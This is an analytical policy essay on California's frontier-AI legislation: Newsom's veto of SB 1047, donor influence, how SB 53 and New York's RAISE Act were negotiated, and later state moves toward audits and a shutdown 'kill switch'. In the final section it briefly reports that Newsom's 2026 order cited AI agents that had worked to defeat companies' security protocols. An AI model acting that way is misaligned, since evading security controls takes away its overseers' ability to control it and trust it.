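Technical uncertainty could explain why the governor said his decision might depend on the last person to call him, and why he convened experts on the day of the veto. He could not wait for their advice because of the signing deadline. But uncertainty does not explain why he resolved his doubts in the industry's favour. He also needed some reason to think that a bad law would do more harm than a delay.

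The state's dependence on technology companies is one possible explanation for Newsom's reluctance. In his veto message he noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and at Dreamforce he warned that "signing the wrong bills" could damage its competitive position. Other governors had similar worries. Pluribus News reported that Colorado's Jared Polis signed an AI law only reluctantly in 2024, while Connecticut's Ned Lamont stopped a similar bill by threatening a veto. Both were Democrats friendly to the industry, so Newsom's reluctance can be explained without reference to his particular donors.

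His own beliefs are probably also part of the explanation. In 2013, eight years before the recall, he published *Citizenville*, a book urging government to adopt new technology faster. He traces his interest in government partly to a city rule that made him install a mop sink in his carpeted wine shop. The children's social media law shows he would regulate technology companies when he saw a clear harm. He was much more wary of rules that might slow the development of the technology itself, as his two vetoes of driverless truck bills also suggest.

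Newsom's concern for the state's economy and his real dislike of rules like those in SB 1047 explain more of his decisions than donor pressure does. Donors could still have influenced him by making those concerns seem more urgent, or by making sure he heard their side from people he trusted.

Conway gave his gift about three years before SB 1047 existed, to help Newsom survive a recall, so its timing cannot settle whether money decided the veto. Donors also tend to support politicians who already agree with them, and the same is often true of friends. Showing that money was decisive would require evidence that Newsom leaned towards signing until a donor intervened, or that he gave in on a bill he would otherwise have supported, and nobody has produced either.

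### Industry money after the veto

The industry's political spending became more organised in August 2025. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a super PAC with more than $100 million in commitments. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Meta announced its own super PAC for California state elections the same month.

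Unlike Conway's gift to Newsom, super PAC money can be used to punish the legislator who writes a bill, long before any governor sees it. Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York Assembly member who had written a frontier AI bill there and was running for Congress. Newsom could not seek a third term in 2026, but spending on state races could still shape the legislature that his successor would deal with.

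Wiener ran for Pelosi's seat in Congress in 2026, and this time he agreed with some of the donors who had fought SB 1047. The Intercept reported that he opposed two proposed wealth taxes, as did Tan and other longstanding backers of his. Pelosi supported one of the taxes. The California branch of the service workers' union SEIU, which had urged Newsom to sign SB 1047, supported both and withdrew its endorsement of Wiener.

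## What happened when later bills were negotiated with governors

After the veto, SB 1047's supporters could bring the bill back in smaller pieces, build a bigger coalition, go to the voters, or work with the expert group that Newsom had just announced. Wiener mostly worked through the governor's process. He introduced a small bill, added the experts' recommendations and negotiated the final text with the governor's office. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

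### Strategies proposed after the veto

The day after the veto, Dean Ball, who had suggested splitting the bill, argued in Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?* that SB 1047 had tried to do too much at once. He said its customer checks for data centres would have been a major dispute on their own, but the public debate was almost entirely about liability.

Rob Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, asked instead whether people worried about catastrophic risk should join a "popular front" behind one large bill that also covered disinformation, AI ethics and the concerns of unions and actors. A governor who can disappoint a small movement may hesitate to disappoint organised labour as well. Ball accepted that this might work but hoped supporters would not try it. He feared it would turn AI safety into a general anti-technology cause and lead to paperwork for every business use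 of AI.

A ballot measure would have avoided the governor, because Californians can pass a statute by popular vote and the governor cannot veto it. Polls had found majority support for SB 1047, but supporters would have had to pay for a statewide campaign against much richer opponents. The legislature also normally cannot amend a law voters have passed unless the measure allows it, which is a serious drawback for rules about a fast-changing technology.

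### How SB 53 became law

Industry could hardly dismiss the leaders of Newsom's expert panel, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, as safety activists. Wiener's office named the three leaders in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had campaigned against SB 1047; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a computing dean at UC Berkeley. In his interview with Frazier and colleagues, Wiener said that two of them had opposed SB 1047 and one was more sympathetic to it, but he didn't say which.

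In early 2025, before the expert group's report came out, Wiener introduced a version of SB 53 with only the two least controversial parts of SB 1047: whistleblower protection and CalCompute, the public computing cluster. He told KQED that he might add some or all of the group's recommendations once they were published. The bill was therefore already moving through the legislature when the experts finished their work.

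The working group's final report, published on 17 June 2025, endorsed no particular bill but recommended transparency about safety practices, whistleblower protection and outside checks, under the motto "trust but verify". It also found that evidence of AI models helping novices towards chemical, biological and nuclear weapons had grown since the March draft. This gave Newsom, from his own experts, the kind of empirical basis he had said SB 1047 lacked in 2024. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* noted that the recommendations mostly resembled the policies he had vetoed, except that the group barely discussed legal liability.

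Wiener then added duties to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and submit to independent audits from 2030. The bill was at its strongest in July, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*. Legislators weakened it in late August, when it left the Assembly's appropriations committee, and again on 5 September. By the time the Assembly voted, they had:

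- removed the independent audits;
- raised the revenue threshold for a "large" developer from $100 million to $500 million a year;
- cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million;
- limited reports of stolen or altered model weights, the core of an AI system, to cases where someone was hurt or killed;
- excluded contractors from the whistleblower protections.

The Assembly passed SB 53 by 57–7 on 12 September, with nine more ayes than SB 1047 had received there. The Senate passed it by 29–8 the next day.

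### What Wiener gave up

Wiener's largest concession was on liability. In the *Scaling Laws* interview, he said that SB 1047's liability approach "didn't fly" and described SB 53 as a transparency law. The Attorney General can fine a company for breaking SB 53's disclosure rules, but the law creates no new liability for the harm its models cause. Wiener also gave up the shutdown requirement and the state's access to unredacted safety plans.

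Supporters still saw value in what was left. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, called it "evidence-generating policy" that could help legislators design later rules. Transformer pointed out that published safety plans might also help courts decide what counts as reasonable care in an ordinary lawsuit. These benefits depend on later legislators and judges using them.

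The bill lost its audit provision even though the governor's own experts had recommended outside checks. Their support helped Wiener argue for the bill as a whole, but it was not enough to keep a provision that others in the negotiation wanted to remove.

The final text of SB 53 also casts doubt on Newsom's 2024 objection to covering only the largest models. He signed the bill even though it uses the same threshold as SB 1047, 10²⁶ computing operations, and reserves most of its duties for companies with over $500 million in revenue. This suggests that the narrow coverage mattered less to him than the burdens SB 1047 would have placed on developers, although he may also have accepted that a disclosure law needs less precise targeting than a liability law.

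### Evidence of talks with Newsom's staff

There is direct evidence that the governor's office took part this time. Erik Mebust, Wiener's communications director, told the Public Press that the late amendments came out of discussions involving the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. When Newsom signed the bill, Wiener thanked him for "working with us to refine the legislation", according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. Sneha Revanur, founder of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, also said her group had worked with Wiener and Newsom.

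Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmakers Hope AI Bill Can Pass Muster With Newsom* (2025) reported on 27 August that Wiener was trying to win over Newsom while negotiating with technology companies. Two weeks of the session remained, so Wiener could still change the bill's text, which he could not do in September 2024.

None of these accounts identifies what Newsom's staff asked for. Wiener told the Public Press that he could not recall many of the details, and his office declined to say who was behind individual edits. The governor's office may have demanded the removal of audits, but it is equally possible that it merely accepted a deal between Wiener and the companies.

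Companies were pressing Newsom directly. In a letter on 11 August, OpenAI asked him to treat developers as complying with state rules if they signed the European Union's AI code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final law lets California accept some future federal rules in place of its own (Tran 2025, *Governing Frontier AI*). This provision is narrower than OpenAI's request, and the similarity does not prove that the letter caused it.

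Industry opposition was also less united than in 2024, so Newsom could sign an AI safety law without siding against the whole industry. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and gave Wiener technical help. Tran reported that OpenAI, Meta and Google lobbied against it, as did trade groups. But Meta called the law "a positive step" after Newsom signed it. Several critics of SB 1047, including Ball and Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz, preferred the new bill.

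### New York's RAISE Act

New York Governor Kathy Hochul did most of her bargaining over the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act after the legislature had voted. Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores wrote the bill, which passed in June 2025. It did not reach Hochul until 9 December, according to JD Supra's *New York Governor Signs Four AI-Related Bills; Vetoes Health Data Privacy Bill*. Technology and venture capital firms lobbied against it in the meantime. The bill would have died if Hochul had taken no action by the end of the year.

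New York governors can ask legislators to agree to pass later changes to a bill, called chapter amendments, in return for signing it. Hochul has often used them instead of a veto (New York Law Journal, 2025). The RAISE Act's sponsors could therefore still save their bill after it passed by giving up parts of it, an option Wiener did not have with SB 1047.

Hochul's first offer was a complete rewrite that copied SB 53 almost word for word, according to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). Wiener's concessions in California had thus become the starting point for negotiations in New York. The two sides reached a stalemate before legislators won some changes, and Hochul signed the bill on 19 December.

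The agreement removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also replaced a test based on developers' computing costs with a threshold of $500 million in annual revenue. That change could exempt some Chinese developers, as well as startups that raise billions from investors but sell very little. The maximum fine for repeat violations fell from $30 million to $3 million.

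Legislators got more than Hochul first offered. Companies must report a serious safety incident, or one they reasonably believe has happened, within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. They must also describe their safety measures in detail, and a new state office will oversee the companies. Gounardes called it "the strongest law in the country", while the New York Law Journal said it went no further in substance than California's. The faster reporting and the new office improve on SB 53, but in both states the governor signed a disclosure law without the original bill's limits on releasing dangerous models.

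Tech:NYC (2025), an industry group, thanked Governor Hochul and welcomed the RAISE Act's alignment with California. She signed the promised amendments on 27 March 2026, and enforcement begins in January 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)*.

### A pharmacy bill and a workplace bill

Newsom vetoed another of Wiener's bills, SB 966, on 28 September 2024, the day before he vetoed SB 1047. SB 966 would have regulated pharmacy benefit managers, the middlemen who negotiate drug prices between insurers, manufacturers and pharmacies. Newsom agreed that the middlemen needed oversight but doubted that the bill's broad licensing scheme would lower prices, and he wanted the state to collect more data first.

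Wiener came back in 2025 with SB 41 and took advice from the administration on the text. Newsom signed it that October. The law bans spread pricing, in which a middleman charges an insurer more for a drug than it pays the pharmacy and keeps the difference. Wiener got a substantial restriction on an industry that had fought him, so SB 41 is a more encouraging example than SB 53. But the state had created a licensing system for these middlemen in its 2025 budget legislation, so part of Newsom's original objection no longer applied when he signed.

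Wiener said 2025 was his first year in the legislature without a veto. He may have become better at working with the governor's office, or he may have chosen bills Newsom was more likely to accept.

Newsom vetoed SB 7, by Senator Jerry McNerney, in October 2025, two weeks after signing SB 53. The bill, which unions campaigned for, would have required employers to tell workers when they used automated systems for decisions such as discipline and dismissal, and to keep a human involved. Newsom vetoed it because he thought its notice requirements were too broad and would cover harmless tools.

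Newsom's veto of SB 7 is hard to reconcile with two theories about SB 1047. He had criticised SB 1047 for ignoring how people used AI, but SB 7 regulated a specific, high-stakes use. SB 7 also had the kind of labour support that Wiblin's popular front was meant to attract. Employers across the economy would have had to comply with SB 7, whereas SB 53 imposed most of its duties on a handful of large AI companies.

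### Why the cases cannot isolate the effect of engagement

| Bill | Contact with the governor's office | Main concessions | Industry position | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | None before passage, by Wiener's account | New regulator and perjury clause | Mostly opposed | Vetoed |
| SB 53 (2025) | Talks before the final votes | Liability, audits, larger fines | Divided | Signed |
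| RAISE Act (2025) | Main bargaining after passage | Ban on unsafe releases, larger fines | Opposed, then partly supportive | Signed with chapter amendments |
| SB 41 (2025) | Advice from the administration | Revised after the veto of SB 966 | Drug middlemen opposed | Signed |
| SB 7 (2025) | Unclear | Narrower duties on employers | Business groups opposed | Vetoed |

The bills that governors helped to shape became law, but their authors had also made large concessions. SB 53 had no liability rules, the industry was split over it, and the governor's own experts backed it. Any of these could have secured Newsom's signature even if his office had never met with the bill author's office. No bill has both been discussed with Newsom's staff from the start and kept SB 1047's main duties, so the effect of negotiation can't be separated from the effects of these other factors.

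Governors also have more reason to spend staff time negotiating over a bill they would like to sign. If Newsom wanted an AI safety law in 2025, that would explain both the talks and the signature. He had good reason to want one, because rejecting SB 53 would have meant rejecting much of the advice he had commissioned, and Transformer suggested that standing up to large technology companies might help him in a presidential race.

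Still, the comparison supports the more modest claim that Wiener and the New York legislators learned through talks what their governors would accept while they could still act on it, though both had to make large concessions.

### California's position in late 2026

A year after SB 53 lost its audit provisions, Newsom signed two laws on outside reviews of AI. SB 813 creates a system for certifying independent organisations that review AI models for safety risks, and AB 1405 sets standards for AI auditors. Newsom described both in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). Illinois now also has an audit law, SB 315.

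In an order issued on 18 September, Newsom told state agencies to develop new safety rules and revived the idea of a "kill switch" for AI systems. The idea had been part of the bill he vetoed two years earlier, as Kuang (2026) noted in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. According to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026), the order asked experts to consider a shutdown mechanism alongside independent audits. It did not yet require such a mechanism.

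Newsom's order cited apparent attempts to build bioweapons with AI, and AI agents that had worked to defeat companies' security protocols. These incidents probably did more to change his position than any improvement in lobbying. He was also in his last months as governor, and public fear of AI had grown. The reversal suggests that a governor's objections can depend heavily on current events and politics, and that advocates who lose a provision may get another chance to pass it.

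Newsom's administration followed the order with an 85-page report in November. Wolffe (2026) reported in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* that on 1 December Newsom said he would issue another order the following week, so that agencies could prepare for AI laws he expected to pass within months. Newsom said four legislators had drafted bills based on the report. McNerney has proposed mandatory safety evaluations, and Senator Josh Becker has proposed a bill to control the pace of AI development.

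The next governor, Democrat Xavier Becerra, will probably decide on those bills. He won the election on 3 November, KQED (2026) reported. In September neither he nor his Republican opponent, Steve Hilton, would commit to firm AI safety policies, according to CalMatters' *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026). In his campaign platform, *Artificial Intelligence*, Becerra acknowledged the danger of AI operating beyond human oversight and promised to work directly with the industry.

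By November Becerra was much more specific. He called Newsom's report "a starting point that I will build on" and said he wanted safety standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and "real shutdown authority" in law. SB 1047 had included versions of all four. He has not said whether he will call a special session, which would allow new AI laws to take effect immediately.
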